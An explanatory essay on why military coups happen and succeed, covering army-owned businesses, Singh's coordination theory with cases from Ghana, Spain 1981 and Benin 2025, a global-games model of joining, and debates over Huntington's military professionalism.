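Leon's 2009 paper assumes that generals value victory in war and a say in non-military policy, such as running banks or building roads, rather than wages. Giving a general these civilian tasks satisfies him and leaves his army less prepared to stage a coup. A politician risks little by doing this when war is unlikely. When war is very likely, the general himself prefers to concentrate on defence. Leon therefore expects coups to be most common when the likelihood of war is between these extremes, because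 the politician needs a prepared army but the general still wants political power. He finds this pattern in data for 1965 to 1999. The model may also explain why so many armies run civilian enterprises.

### Military-owned business in Pakistan and Egypt

In some countries, the army owns companies that sell goods and services to the public, and it uses the profits to benefit officers and soldiers. Prina (2017), in *Taking Care of Their Own*, argues that rulers grant armies these businesses when they feel politically insecure, to reduce the risk of a coup. The rulers also exempt the businesses from taxes and customs duties and subsidise their start-up costs.

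A ruler facing the commitment problem can make his promise easier for officers to trust by giving the army a business instead of a pay rise. A government can cancel next year's pay rise in its budget, but an army that controls a company can collect the income itself, so the ruler has given up some of his power to break the bargain. He has also weakened his control over the officers, since civilians normally discipline an army through its budget.

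Such a business makes the status quo more valuable to officers, but it can also give them a reason to attempt a coup if a new government threatens to take it away. In the earlier example, an officer values a successful coup at 10, a failed one at −30 and doing nothing at 0, so he needs a 75 per cent chance of success. If a share in the army's companies makes doing nothing worth 5, he needs an 87.5 per cent chance. If a new government then threatens to confiscate the companies and punish those who ran them, so that doing nothing is worth −5, he needs only a 62.5 per cent chance.

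Using his own dataset of military-controlled enterprises, Prina found that these businesses reduce the risk of coups, though the size of the effect depends on the type of regime and the country's wealth. The finding is notable because a simple comparison would tend to hide this benefit if rulers mainly give businesses to armies they already fear.

Pakistan's army has a large stake in the civilian economy. Ibrahim cites the political scientist Veena Kukreja, who writes that the army's expansion into industry and commerce gave it an interest in the government's industrial policies. The army also runs its own welfare and charity system. Its officers therefore have reason to care about decisions that would not concern an army funded entirely from its budget. Ibrahim suggests that poor economic conditions may have helped motivate Pakistan's coups. A slump would threaten an army's businesses as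 well as its funding.

Pakistan's army has had an economic role both in periods when it took power and in periods when it did not. The country has spent 33 years under direct military rule but has had no successful coup since 1999. Its officers may have become content with their position, or they may be able to protect it without taking office. The Carnegie Endowment's essays describe the army as often treating private business as an ally in the ruling order, which would make a takeover less necessary.

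In Egypt, according to the same collection, the army sees private business as a potential political challenger. The regime that followed the 2013 coup continued to exclude the business allies of former president Hosni Mubarak and denied independent tycoons a role in economic policy. With weak private competitors and favourable regulations, the army expanded its business interests, often in predatory ways. This shows what the army gained from holding power after 2013, but it is weaker evidence of why it overthrew President Mohamed Morsi. The constitution adopted under Morsi in 2012 reserved the post of defence minister for an officer, so he was not simply stripping the army of its privileges. Mass protests against him also gave officers other reasons to act and a public justification.

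Business interests are also a weaker guarantee of loyalty during an uprising than in quiet times. Soliman's *'Defection-Proofed' Militaries and Authoritarian Regime Survival* lists military-owned businesses among the rewards that autocrats use to secure their armies, but notes that a revolution's success still depends on whether the army defects. An officer who expects the ruler to fall may protect the army's companies best by abandoning him. Egypt's army did not save Mubarak in 2011, and its businesses continued after he fell.

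### Telling a corporate motive from a pretext

The timing of a coup is often better evidence of its motive than the official explanation. Sharif had already been accused of corruption before October 1999. That month he dismissed Musharraf as army chief while Musharraf was on a flight home, and the army took over within hours. This suggests that corruption was at least partly a pretext. The timing does not show whether the real motive was corporate or personal, because the dismissal threatened both the army's control over its own leadership and Musharraf's career. Evidence that generals with no ties to Musharraf had objected to Sharif's interference would favour the corporate explanation.

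What officers do with power also suggests their motives. In Algeria, the army used an anti-corruption campaign to contain the movement that had forced out the president in 2019 and to rebuild the ruling coalition, according to the Carnegie Endowment's essays. A sincere campaign would have pursued the army's allies as readily as its opponents. Turkey's officers, by contrast, took power in 1980 to end labour activism and political violence, and three years later returned government to civilians whose programme they did not favour. Self-interest alone does not easily explain that decision, although an army can keep its privileges after leaving office.

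Honduras shows why gains made after a coup are uncertain evidence of why officers intervened. After removing Zelaya, the armed forces took a larger role in politics, policing and public services, and in 2011 the government created a security council that officers dominated. The army may have wanted these gains from the start, or the elite may have granted them as a reward for its help. Documents from before the coup, such as a demand for new powers that Zelaya had refused, could show which explanation is right. A grievance recorded before a coup is much better evidence than a broadcast made afterwards, when officers have a takeover to justify.

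## Why do some coup attempts win over the rest of the army?

A grievance can explain why a few officers start a coup, but those officers rarely command enough troops to defeat the rest of the army. In Spain in February 1981, about 200 members of the Civil Guard, a militarised police force, captured the lower house of parliament, while a general in Valencia put about 1,800 men and dozens of tanks on the streets. The outcome depended on the rest of Spain's armed forces, which had not moved.

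Most units are uncommitted when a coup begins. Their commanders may dislike the government as much as the plotters do, but joining a coup that fails can mean prison or death, and defending a government that falls is dangerous too. Each commander therefore wants to end up on the winning side, and the outcome depends largely on what the other uncommitted commanders do.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is a *coordination game*, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and so acts on what he expects them to do. Plotters succeed by convincing the rest of the army that they have already won, which becomes true if enough officers believe it and fall into line.

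Singh contrasts his theory with two others. The first treats coups as battles, which the stronger or more skilful side wins. The historian Danny Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) links this view to Edward Luttwak's handbook on coups, which emphasises secrecy, speed and good intelligence. The second treats coups as elections, in which officers support the side they agree with and the more popular side wins. If Singh is right, a small and unpopular group can take power because everyone expects it to, and a large and popular one can fail.

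### Evidence from Ghana and the Soviet Union

Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups, and he studied seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 in detail. According to Orbach, most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They said self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers forced them to pick the likely winner. Beth Rabinowitz reports in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that the officers were also reluctant to sacrifice their men for a lost cause or have them fire on comrades.

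This would explain why most coups involve little bloodshed. The low bloodshed doesn't rule out the battle view, because a weaker side that knows it would lose may also give up without fighting. Like other stated motives, the officers' accounts may be self-serving, and they describe decisions made years earlier.

The 1967 attempt to overthrow Ghana's ruling junta, the National Liberation Council, is hard to interpret. Singh argues that the plotters nearly succeeded because they controlled the flow of information, creating a "fog of coup" that discouraged senior officers from resisting. But the attempt collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters. Rabinowitz concludes that these officers' loyalty overcame the plotters' control of information, which counts against Singh's theory. Singh could reply that the loyal officers had realised how weak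 the plotters were, but he would need evidence of what those officers believed at the time.

The Soviet coup attempt of August 1991 supports his argument better. Top military officers backed the coup, and the plotters had far more force than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who led the resistance. Yeltsin's side spread misinformation that the plotters were decrepit old men whose troops were deserting in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would disobey, and they called off their attack on the parliament at the last moment.

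The battle view can't easily explain why the stronger side gave up, but the election view can if many soldiers really would have refused to fire on Yeltsin's supporters out of sympathy. In that case, the plotters' fears were partly justified, and misinformation was only one reason for their retreat.

### Making victory look certain

Singh's theory explains why plotters so often head for radio and television stations, as soldiers did in August 2026 when they tried to seize Niger's state broadcaster. Luttwak and others had already stressed the value of these stations, and Singh adds that what the plotters say on air is crucial. In his view, they should say little about the justice of their cause and announce that they have won and that the army's most important commanders support them. Hugo Chávez's coup attempt in Venezuela had widespread support, but Singh argues that it failed because its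 message was garbled.

A broadcast can create what game theorists call *common knowledge* among officers, which private telephone calls can't. A colonel who learns by telephone that a nearby brigade has joined the coup doesn't know whether other colonels have heard the news. If he hears it on national radio, he knows that they have probably heard it too, and that they can assume he has. Singh draws on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*.

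The message also has to be believable. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might be used in coups, retells Singh's argument in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP. He says that plotters who claimed every citizen's support would sound false, but they could convincingly claim to have the senior generals behind them, especially if soldiers hold key buildings and nobody contradicts the claim.

Davidson describes a similar tactic that plotters use in private. They call the army's senior commanders to a meeting, tell them everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait for objections. A commander who objects has to do so alone, without knowing who else is in the plot. If nobody objects, each commander has reason to think the others agree.

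A minority can also win this way. In Davidson's example, a tenth of the army storms the important buildings and threatens key commanders into silence. Most soldiers may prefer the old government, but asking around is dangerous, so they never discover that they are the majority.

Coup plotters can control a television station and still fail. During Turkey's failed coup in July 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster TRT, the news channel CNN Türk and the newspaper *Hürriyet*. But President Erdoğan was still free, and he addressed the nation through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties denounced the coup.

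Orbach concludes that a single broadcast matters less in a country with many channels and social media, and that Singh was too quick to dismiss street protests. The Turkish case still fits the idea that expectations matter, because Erdoğan's appearance contradicted the plotters' claim to be in control. The case also suggests that plotters must now compete with the government's message because they can no longer silence it.

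### Do officers' political beliefs matter?

Orbach's main objection is that Singh underrates ideology. Singh's data begin in 1950, and seven of his eight case studies come from one African country, so Orbach looks at two earlier coups elsewhere.

On 20 July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and overthrow his government. Many other officers at first believed the plotters' assurances that the whole army had joined them. But the plotters failed to capture the radio stations, and Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, announced on air that Hitler was alive. Even some of the plotters' supporters then deserted them. This fits Singh's theory well, but both sides had assumed from the start that the coup could succeed only if Hitler died, because soldiers who admired him would not follow their generals against him.

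In February 1936, Japanese junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo and assassinated several political and military leaders. The army's leadership was divided, and some officers considered joining. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to crush the revolt and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. Officers who sympathised with the rebels could not defy an emperor they regarded as divine, and the coup failed.

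Singh's theory can accommodate both cases if ideology works partly by shaping what officers expect others to do. A German colonel who privately despised Hitler would still have expected his troops to obey Hitler, so their beliefs affected his decision even though he didn't share them. Rabinowitz makes the related point that a government's popularity may determine whether plotters can produce a convincing message. The election view and the coordination view are therefore less opposed than Singh suggests.

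This flexibility also makes Singh's theory harder to test, because almost anything that influences a coup can be said to influence expectations. The best evidence for the theory comes from officers who supported a side they disliked because they expected it to win. Singh's interviews are valuable because some officers in them say they put their political beliefs aside.

### Why senior officers succeed more often

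Singh also tested his theory on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. He groups them by the position of their leaders. Generals usually lead coups from the top. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead coups from the middle. Captains, lower-ranking officers and enlisted soldiers lead coups from the bottom.

He found that coups are more likely to succeed when their leaders hold higher rank. A general can summon other commanders or use his connections to convince them that the matter is settled. Junior officers lack this influence, so their coups are harder to carry out and more likely to turn violent.

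Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found a similar pattern in their own data for 1950 to 2017. They divide plotters into two groups. *Elite officers* belong to the political elite, for example as defence ministers, service chiefs or members of a junta, while *combat officers* are outsiders, mostly of middle or low rank. Their success rates imply the following totals:

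| Leaders | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76.4% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 48% |

These groups do not match Singh's levels exactly. Colonel Nasser's coup in Egypt in 1952 counts as a combat officers' coup, even though a general took part. His move against that general in 1954 counts as an elite officers' coup, because Nasser had joined the junta by then. Albrecht and colleagues also require plotters to hold power for ten days, compared with seven in Powell and Thyne's data.

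The gap is large, but it doesn't prove that coordination causes it. The battle view also predicts that generals will do better, because they command more troops. Insiders may find it easier to reach the president.

Elite officers may also wait for better odds. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters move as soon as their chances justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate reflects how much they stand to gain and lose. If many officers, like the one in the earlier example, need a 75 per cent chance of success and act the moment they have it, about three-quarters of their attempts will succeed. A minister with a comfortable position may wait for better odds than a desperate captain would, which could explain part of the gap.

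Singh also found that the outcomes of coups are linked over time, as a review in Australian Outlook notes. Officers may judge a new attempt by how earlier ones ended. Rabinowitz is sceptical, because officers could just as easily blame past failures on incompetent coup leaders.

### A model of the decision to join

Game theorists model this problem mathematically as a *global game*. Baker and colleagues apply this model to coups. They call the players citizens but note that the same reasoning applies to military officers.

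Each soldier decides whether to join a coup. If he joins, he gains b if it succeeds and loses k if it fails. If he stays out, he neither gains nor loses anything. The coup succeeds if the share of soldiers who join is at least θ, the strength of the regime. When θ is 0.4, for example, the regime falls if 40 per cent or more join. A regime with θ at or below 0 will fall even if nobody joins, and one with θ above 1 will survive even if everybody does.

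Suppose first that every soldier knows θ is exactly 0.4. Soldiers then gain by joining if they expect all the others to join, but are better off staying out if they expect all the others to stay out. Everyone joining and everyone staying out are therefore both stable outcomes, and the model can't predict which will happen.

Now suppose that nobody knows θ exactly. Each soldier has his own slightly inaccurate estimate, perhaps based on what he has seen of the presidential guard, and he joins if his estimate falls below a certain cutoff. A soldier whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between joining and staying out. If he thinks the coup has a probability p of succeeding, this means that

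p × b = (1 − p) × k, so p = k / (b + k).

The next step is to work out what p is for this soldier. His estimate of θ is nearly exact, but he has no idea whether it is higher or lower than his comrades' estimates. As far as he knows, the share of them with lower estimates could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Those with lower estimates will join. The coup needs a share of at least θ, so he puts its chance of success at 1 − θ. Setting this equal to k / (b + k) gives the threshold:

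θ* = b / (b + k).

The coup succeeds if θ is at or below this threshold and fails if it is above.

If a soldier would gain as much from success as he would lose from failure, b equals k and the threshold is 0.5. The coup can then topple any regime that would fall to half the army or less. If he would lose three times as much from failure as he would gain from success, the threshold is b / (b + 3b), or 0.25. A regime with θ = 0.4 falls in the first case and survives in the second. In the second case, every soldier would still gain if they all joined, but they stay out because each fears the others will.

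In the model, staying out is safe, but this is often untrue. If soldiers who stay out of a successful coup lose c in the purge that follows, joining becomes more attractive and the threshold rises to (b + c) / (b + c + k). With b at 10, k at 30 and c at 20, the threshold doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. Plotters therefore have a reason to threaten officers who try to stay neutral, and governments have a reason to punish them.

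### How closely armies fit the model

The formula also assumes that all soldiers have the same gains and losses, decide at the same moment, and count equally. In a real coup, commanders can wait for hours to see what others do, and a tank battalion near the palace matters more than a supply depot in the provinces. Capozza's own model gives weight to arms, command and proximity, but none to numbers alone.

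When estimates are nearly exact, the model also predicts that everyone joins a successful coup and nobody joins one that fails. Baker and colleagues acknowledge a possible difficulty here, since real failed coups do have participants.

The formula also fits Singh's theory poorly. It holds only when soldiers' private estimates of the regime's strength are much more precise than the information they share. Their shared beliefs about its strength then have no effect on the threshold, so a broadcast can matter only by changing b, k or θ. If a broadcast instead gives everyone the same precise information, the model can again have two stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what soldiers expect each other to do. Singh's account is closer to this second case, which has no single threshold.

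Baker and colleagues also estimate how inaccurate the private estimates are. In most of their fuller models, the typical error is about 1.75 times as large as the unexplained variation in regime strength, so the private estimates are far from exact. This result depends on a rough measure of participation, because no dataset records how many soldiers joined each coup. Baker and colleagues assume that more than 90 per cent of potential participants joined coups labelled "popular" and fewer than 10 per cent joined those labelled "conspiratorial".

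Of the 82 popular coups, 71 succeeded, while all 198 conspiratorial ones failed. This appears to be strong evidence that participation decides the outcome, but it is weaker if the conspiratorial cases were only plots or if some coups became popular because they were winning.

Researchers have tested global games in the laboratory, where volunteers choose between a safe option and one that pays only if enough others choose it. Baker and colleagues cite Heinemann (2024), who found only limited support for the theory's predictions, and Helland and colleagues (2021), who found that a simpler account, *level-k reasoning*, often explains people's choices better. In this account, people think only a few steps ahead. One person might choose based on the assumption that the others choose at random, while another might choose based on the assumption that everyone else is reasoning like the first person.

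These results make the exact threshold doubtful. The general prediction that soldiers are less likely to join when they have more to lose from failure is easier to believe, because it doesn't require them to reason perfectly. Laboratory volunteers also risk only small sums of money, so their behaviour may not show how officers act when their lives are at stake.

### Spain, February 1981

Forty-five years after Spain's failed coup, the government published 153 secret documents about it (Euronews, 2026). They help explain why the rest of the army did not join.

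The main plotters were Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero, who led the Civil Guards into parliament, Lieutenant General Jaime Milans del Bosch in Valencia, and General Alfonso Armada. All three claimed to speak for King Juan Carlos I, according to Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026). This claim was powerful in a coordination game because a commander who believed it would expect his colleagues to follow the king, so joining would seem safe.

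The king was free to contradict them. Ara's *What do the 23-F papers leave unresolved?* describes an unsigned document in the files that gives an almost hour-by-hour account. According to the document, the king reaffirmed between 8 and 9 p.m. his decision to order all the captains general, who commanded Spain's military regions, to maintain the constitutional order. The message went out at 10:35 p.m. He also rejected the coup on television. Catalan News' *Declassified documents reveal that 6 intelligence agents were involved in 1981 coup* reports that at 4 a.m. he told Milans del Bosch that "this must end once and for all".

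The plotters later criticised themselves for leaving the king free and treating him "as if he were a gentleman", as quoted in Spain in English's *Declassified documents in Spain lift shadow over former king Juan Carlos* (2026). Their explanation fits Singh's theory, although defeated plotters are not impartial judges of why they failed. The battle view can explain why such a small force lost, but it less easily explains why the leaders thought that force would be enough. They seem to have been counting on other commanders to join.

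The election view is harder to dismiss. Some commanders may have obeyed out of loyalty to the king or belief in the constitution, whatever they expected their colleagues to do. The king had contacted the regional commanders before the 10:35 message, but the published files do not include what they said. Singh's explanation would gain support if they asked how other regions were responding, but loyalty would be the better explanation if they only promised to obey.

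### Benin, December 2025

In Benin, the plotters broadcast their message but failed to win over the army. On 7 December 2025, soldiers attacked the homes of President Patrice Talon and senior military officials in Cotonou, the country's largest city, according to International IDEA's *Government foils coup attempt amid election preparations* (2025). A small group then announced on state television that Talon was no longer president, complaining of insecurity in the north and the exclusion of opposition candidates from the coming elections.

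Benin's army defeated the rebels within hours, with help from Nigeria and France. President Talon later said that "no significant segment of the army joined", as quoted in AFP's *Benin president says bulk of military not behind failed coup* (2025), and that the leaders had recruited young trainee soldiers. He had an interest in making the revolt look small, but the speed of its defeat suggests he was right.

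The plotters had grievances that might have appealed to many soldiers, but they gave uncommitted units little reason to think the coup would succeed. The alleged leader, Pascal Tigri, was a lieutenant colonel, which places the attempt in the middle of Singh's hierarchy. The plotters also claimed to have removed President Talon, but he was still free and announced that same day that the coup had failed.

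The battle view also offers a good explanation of why the Benin coup attempt failed. Benin made two urgent requests for air support, and Nigeria sent fighter jets to dislodge soldiers from key installations, according to bne IntelliNews' *Nigerian president praises military for helping foil Benin coup attempt* (2025). Channels TV's *Benin President Says Situation ‘Under Control’ After Coup Attempt* describes a swift response by loyal forces, supported by Nigerian air strikes and troops. The requests suggest that Talon's government was not sure its own forces would be enough.

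The jets may have influenced the outcome both by attacking the rebels and by showing hesitant commanders that the government was likely to win. If most units had already sided with Talon before the aircraft arrived, Nigeria's firepower probably shortened the coup without deciding its outcome. If they were still waiting, the intervention may have persuaded them to back him.

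## Do professional training and military culture keep soldiers out of politics?

Some of the Spanish commanders who ignored the plotters in 1981 may have believed that removing a government was not their job. An officer who holds that belief firmly won't join a coup even if he has a grievance and expects the plotters to win. Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) is the best-known account of where the belief comes from. He thought governments could produce it by making officers professionals and then leaving them to do their work.

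### Huntington's argument

Huntington starts from the idea that officers form a profession, as doctors and lawyers do. They have an *expertise* that takes years of study, which he called the "management of violence". They have a *responsibility* to their client, society as a whole. They also have a *corporate identity*, with their own schools, ranks and entry standards, which sets them apart from amateurs and mercenaries.

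Huntington also assumed a clear division in which politicians decide whether to go to war and for what purpose, and officers decide how to fight. He expected that officers left free to run military affairs would concentrate on their own work and come to see politics as foreign to it. *Counterinsurgency, Military Education, and the Erosion of Apolitical Professionalism* (Chisholm, 2018) quotes his phrase for the result, an officer corps that is "politically sterile and neutral".

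Huntington called this arrangement *objective control*. Under *subjective control*, one civilian group, such as a party or a social class, controls the army by tying it to the group. Communist parties did this with political officers, who watched commanders from inside the army. Such an army threatens the group's rivals and may promote officers for loyalty over skill. Huntington expected objective control to give any legitimate government an army that obeyed and fought well.

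Huntington's book still shapes how American officers see themselves. *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (Brooks 2020) quotes Major General William Rapp, a former commandant of the Army War College, who wrote that soldiers have been "raised on Huntingtonian logic" since they were junior lieutenants.

### Professional armies that turned on their governments

The French army brought down the Fourth Republic in 1958, a year after Huntington's book appeared, and later plotted against the next government. Brazil's army overthrew an elected government in 1964. Chisholm judges professionalism by how extensively an army educates its officers. On that measure, the French army was among the most professional in the world, and the Brazilian army was the most professional in Latin America. Economic development doesn't explain what they did, because France was rich and industrial (income per head was $6,988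 in 1958) and Brazil was poor and mostly rural ($2,472 in 1964).

Samuel Finer's objection to Huntington fits both cases. In Huntington's theory, an officer's duty is to serve, but officers still have to decide whom they serve. Finer argued that professional officers may see themselves as servants of the state, which is permanent, and regard the government as temporary and capable of betraying it. A strong corporate identity then gives them the confidence to act together.

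If political neutrality is part of the definition of a professional, no coup could count against Huntington's theory, because he could reply that officers who overthrow a government have stopped being professionals. Brooks raises this problem, as does the political scientist Brian Taylor (2001) in *Russia's Passive Army*. Chisholm avoids it by using officers' schooling, rather than their behavior, to measure professionalism.

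A better reply is that objective control was never properly tested, because weak governments in Paris and Brasília had failed to do their part. But weak governments don't always fall to their armies. France's Third Republic was also weak, and its army never seriously threatened it, even during the Dreyfus affair, a bitter national dispute over an officer's wrongful conviction for treason.

### What the officers were learning

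In the 1950s, French officers lost a war against a revolutionary movement in Indochina and fought another in Algeria. Their doctrine of *guerre révolutionnaire* (revolutionary war) treated such conflicts as struggles over ideology and society as well as territory. Chisholm traces how Brazilian officers, who had long-standing ties to the French army, adapted these ideas into a "doctrine of national security" that their war college taught.

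The political scientist Alfred Stepan called this kind of training the "new professionalism", to distinguish it from the "old professionalism" of armies that prepare to fight other armies. Officers planning for a foreign war study tanks and supply lines, but officers trying to prevent a revolution have to study why peasants rebel, which leads them to land ownership, wages, schools and the failings of politicians. They finish the course with opinions on how to run the country and with colleagues who share them. Brazil had rural unrest in 1964 but no immediate armed threat, so the officers' alarm probably came partly from what they had learned to look for.

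Huntington could accept most of this. In 1962 he distinguished between armies that face other states and armies that handle internal security. He could say that Brazil's army became political because it left the military sphere, and that the remedy is to return it to defending against other states. This is close to Michael Desch's view that foreign threats strengthen civilian control.

The reply has two problems. It makes the army's mission more important than its professionalism, and it does not specify who decides what counts as a military matter. French and Brazilian officers widened the definition in their own schools, using the kind of autonomy that Huntington recommended.

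France provides stronger evidence than Brazil that doctrine mattered, because the French army had mostly stayed out of politics since helping to end the Second Republic in 1851. Brazil's army had claimed a right to arbitrate in politics since 1889, when it overthrew the emperor, who had previously held that role, so its officers hardly needed a new theory to justify a coup. But Chisholm acknowledges that in both countries the doctrine may have been a cover for factional rivalry or other interests.

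The wider Latin American record partly supports Stepan but suggests a limit to his argument. Frederick Nunn's *Latin American Military-Civilian Relations between World War II and the New World Order* describes the armies of Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru as the region's outstanding examples of "professional militarism". These armies had also been the main recipients of European military training. Huntington would predict the opposite. However, Bolivia, which is not in this group, had more coup attempts than Argentina.

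Internal missions do not always make an army political. In an essay for the William J. Perry Center, David Pion-Berlin argues that Latin American armies now take on such missions at the request of elected leaders, to solve specific problems, and hope for larger budgets and better pay in return. Earlier armies, by contrast, rewrote their doctrines to make the wider role permanent. If he is right, the danger comes more from officers deciding for themselves that they need such a mission than from the mission itself.

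### Should officers live apart from society?

Huntington wanted officers to be separate from civilian society in their outlook as well as their daily lives. The sociologist Morris Janowitz disagreed in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). He thought officers should avoid party politics but could not avoid some political role, and he wanted their education to prepare them for it. He believed close ties to society and a sense of military honour would do more to keep officers loyal than isolation would.

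Soldiers who are isolated from civilians can come to hold them in contempt. Chisholm begins with *The Centurions*, a 1960 French novel about officers estranged by the wars in Indochina and Algeria from the civilians they serve. The officers mutiny in the sequel. Real officers can also be suspicious of politicians. In a 2009 survey of American army officers by Heidi Urben, which Brooks cites, 55 per cent agreed that civilians' main motive for giving the military orders is often partisan politics.

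Huntington could answer that an army that resembles its society will also share its political divisions. Brooks cites studies showing that American officers have increasingly identified with a political party, mainly the Republicans, since the 1970s. Huntington would probably blame too little separation from civilian society, while Janowitz would blame poor political education. Evidence from one army can't show which of them is right, so researchers would need to compare armies that differ in how closely they are tied to civilian life.

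### Can an apolitical army weaken civilian control?

Brooks argues that officers who think of themselves as apolitical can fail to notice when they are acting politically. This criticism applies even to an army that will never attempt a coup.

Her main example is resignation in protest. A general who resigns just before the president makes a decision may think he is following his conscience, but he also rallies opposition and makes the decision politically riskier. In surveys from the late 1990s, 28 per cent of veterans who had held high-level positions said leaving the service in protest was an appropriate response to an "unwise" order. By 2013 the figure was 63 per cent, and 23 per cent thought an officer should resist such an order even at the risk of a court martial.

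Brooks also points out that Huntington's own book says professional standards justify disobeying a politician's order, whatever the law says, when the order is militarily absurd and has no political implications. Few wartime orders would meet both conditions. Brooks worries that officers may take a broader lesson from such passages, that they have a right to autonomy and that civilian oversight violates it. Peter Feaver's agency theory starts from the opposite assumption, that politicians have to monitor officers because officers may *shirk*, or do what they prefer instead of what civilians asked.

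The 2009 American review of strategy in Afghanistan illustrates her concern. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force there, asked for 40,000 more troops for a counterinsurgency campaign. Civilian officials repeatedly warned that corruption in the Afghan government and Pakistan's sheltering of the Taliban could ruin the plan even if the troops fought well. According to Brooks, military leaders tended to gloss over these problems and concentrate on how to carry out the campaign. McChrystal later recalled telling his staff, "We are technicians. We are going to use the Sam Huntington model here."

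Apolitical norms also give officers little guidance when a politician claims the military's support. In February 2017, while talking about his election victory at an air force base, President Donald Trump told the audience, "you like me, and I like you". The public may think commanders agree if they stay silent after such a speech, but objecting makes them appear to be taking the other side.

Huntington could reply that much of this behaviour breaks his rules. Someone on McChrystal's staff leaked his assessment to the press during the review, according to Robert Gates, then secretary of defence, and a "politically sterile" staff would not have done that. Brooks would answer that Huntington's ideas made the leak effective. In a 2013 survey, 83 per cent of American civilians agreed that a president at war should basically follow the generals' advice, so a president who publicly overrules them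 suffers politically.

Brooks gives stronger evidence that the problem exists than that Huntington's norms cause it. She acknowledges that any large organisation wants autonomy, and she has no comparison group of officers who were trained differently. Some of the surveys even suggest that the norms are weak. Urben also found that a third of the officers thought there should be no limits on their public political expression, which is contrary to what Huntington taught. McChrystal's remark is more persuasive because he named the theory he was following.

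### Culture as a separate explanation

Huntington's concept of professionalism is mostly about skills, careers and autonomy. *Organisational culture* is the set of beliefs officers share about the army's proper role, including who should rule the state. Military schools pass on both, but equally good schools in different armies can teach opposite beliefs about politics.

Taylor tests this explanation on Russia. He defines *military intervention* as the use or threat of force by soldiers to change who leads the state. He distinguishes it from *military arbitration*, in which rival leaders both claim lawful power and the army has to choose whose orders to obey. An army may also take no part in deciding who leads. Lobbying over budgets doesn't count as intervention, because it isn't an attempt to decide who rules.

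Most research on military intervention has looked only at coups. Even if every coup in a sample followed a cut in the army's budget, that would not show that the cuts caused the coups, because countries without coups may have cut their armies' budgets just as often. Taylor therefore looks for cases in which officers had motive and opportunity but did not intervene.

Russia in the 1990s is such a case. Between 1992 and the end of the decade, its armed forces shrank by almost two-thirds and their budget fell by at least 62 per cent. More than 125,000 officers had no apartment of their own, and for several years more than 70 per cent were regularly paid late. In 1998 the defence ministry issued instructions on foraging for food in forests. The state was also too weak to collect its taxes or enforce its laws in the regions. At a conference in early 1997, Russian specialists estimated a 60 per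 cent chance of a coup, chaos or the army's disintegration within 12 to 18 months, but there was no coup.

Taylor compares what four explanations would predict for the decade and for its most serious political crisis, in October 1993:

| Explanation | 1992–1999 | October 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak state | Intervention or arbitration | Intervention or arbitration |
| Corporate interests | Intervention | Army backs whoever will protect its interests |
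| Divided army or rival forces | No intervention | Army splits, or other forces oppose it |
| Organisational culture | No intervention | Army stays neutral, then backs the most legitimate side |
| **What happened** | No intervention, one arbitration | Army stayed neutral, then obeyed the president |

The crisis began on 21 September 1993, when Russian President Boris Yeltsin dissolved parliament by decree. Parliament declared the decree unconstitutional and named Vice President Alexander Rutskoy, a former general, as president. The army's leaders insisted they were "outside politics". After Rutskoy's supporters attacked the mayor's office and the main television tower, Yeltsin went to the defence ministry at 2 a.m. on 4 October to ask the army to storm the parliament building. Defence Minister Pavel Grachev demanded a written order, and the army attacked the building once he had it.

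The army's backing of Yeltsin over Rutskoy is poor evidence that armies pursue their corporate interests, because Rutskoy was more sympathetic to the army. Taylor concludes that officers wanted to stay out of the conflict and, when they couldn't, obeyed the legitimate head of state. But both men claimed to be that head of state, so officers who believed in obeying the lawful president still had to decide which man that was. Grachev's demand for a written order also suggests that he wanted to avoid blame.

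Divisions within the army may also have made it cautious. Grachev and Yeltsin both said later that they had feared a split. Taylor doubts that this explains a decade of inaction, because studies of other countries find that divided armies attempt coups at least as often as united ones. He suggests in *Politics and the Russian Army* that disunity makes coup attempts more frequent, though unity may help them succeed.

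### How to measure what officers believe

A cultural explanation can easily become circular. If the only evidence that officers believe in civilian rule is that they haven't staged a coup, the belief can't explain why they haven't. Taylor therefore looks for evidence of their beliefs elsewhere.

Opinion polls are one source of evidence on officers' attitudes. In several polls from 1992 to 1997, 75 to 90 per cent of Russian officers opposed military rule and army involvement in politics. Officers may give pollsters the answers they think are acceptable, but officers elsewhere have answered very differently. In Ecuador in the 1950s and 1960s, fewer than 20 per cent of officers thought it illegitimate for the military to take part in domestic politics.

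Taylor also examined what officers wrote for one another. In the Russian army's main journal, *Military Herald*, fewer than 0.3 per cent of articles between 1985 and 1993 dealt with internal security, even though the state was falling apart for much of that time. French military journals in the 1950s and Brazilian ones in the 1950s and 1960s increasingly discussed internal threats. This evidence is useful because the journals began to change before the coups.

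He also gives weight to public statements, such as Grachev's repeated claim that the army was "outside politics". PONARS Eurasia's *The Russian Military Outside Politics* explains that the phrase means officers should not decide who rules, except by voting like other citizens. Such statements, like coup leaders' broadcasts, are weaker evidence than anonymous polls.

Taylor's historical evidence comes closest to being circular. He traces the Russian army's apolitical tradition to 1825, when a failed revolt by officers known as the Decembrists taught other officers the risks of intervening. But much of the evidence that the tradition lasted is that officers kept obeying, even when Stalin had thousands of them killed in 1937 and 1938. Fear could explain their obedience as well as belief in the tradition could.

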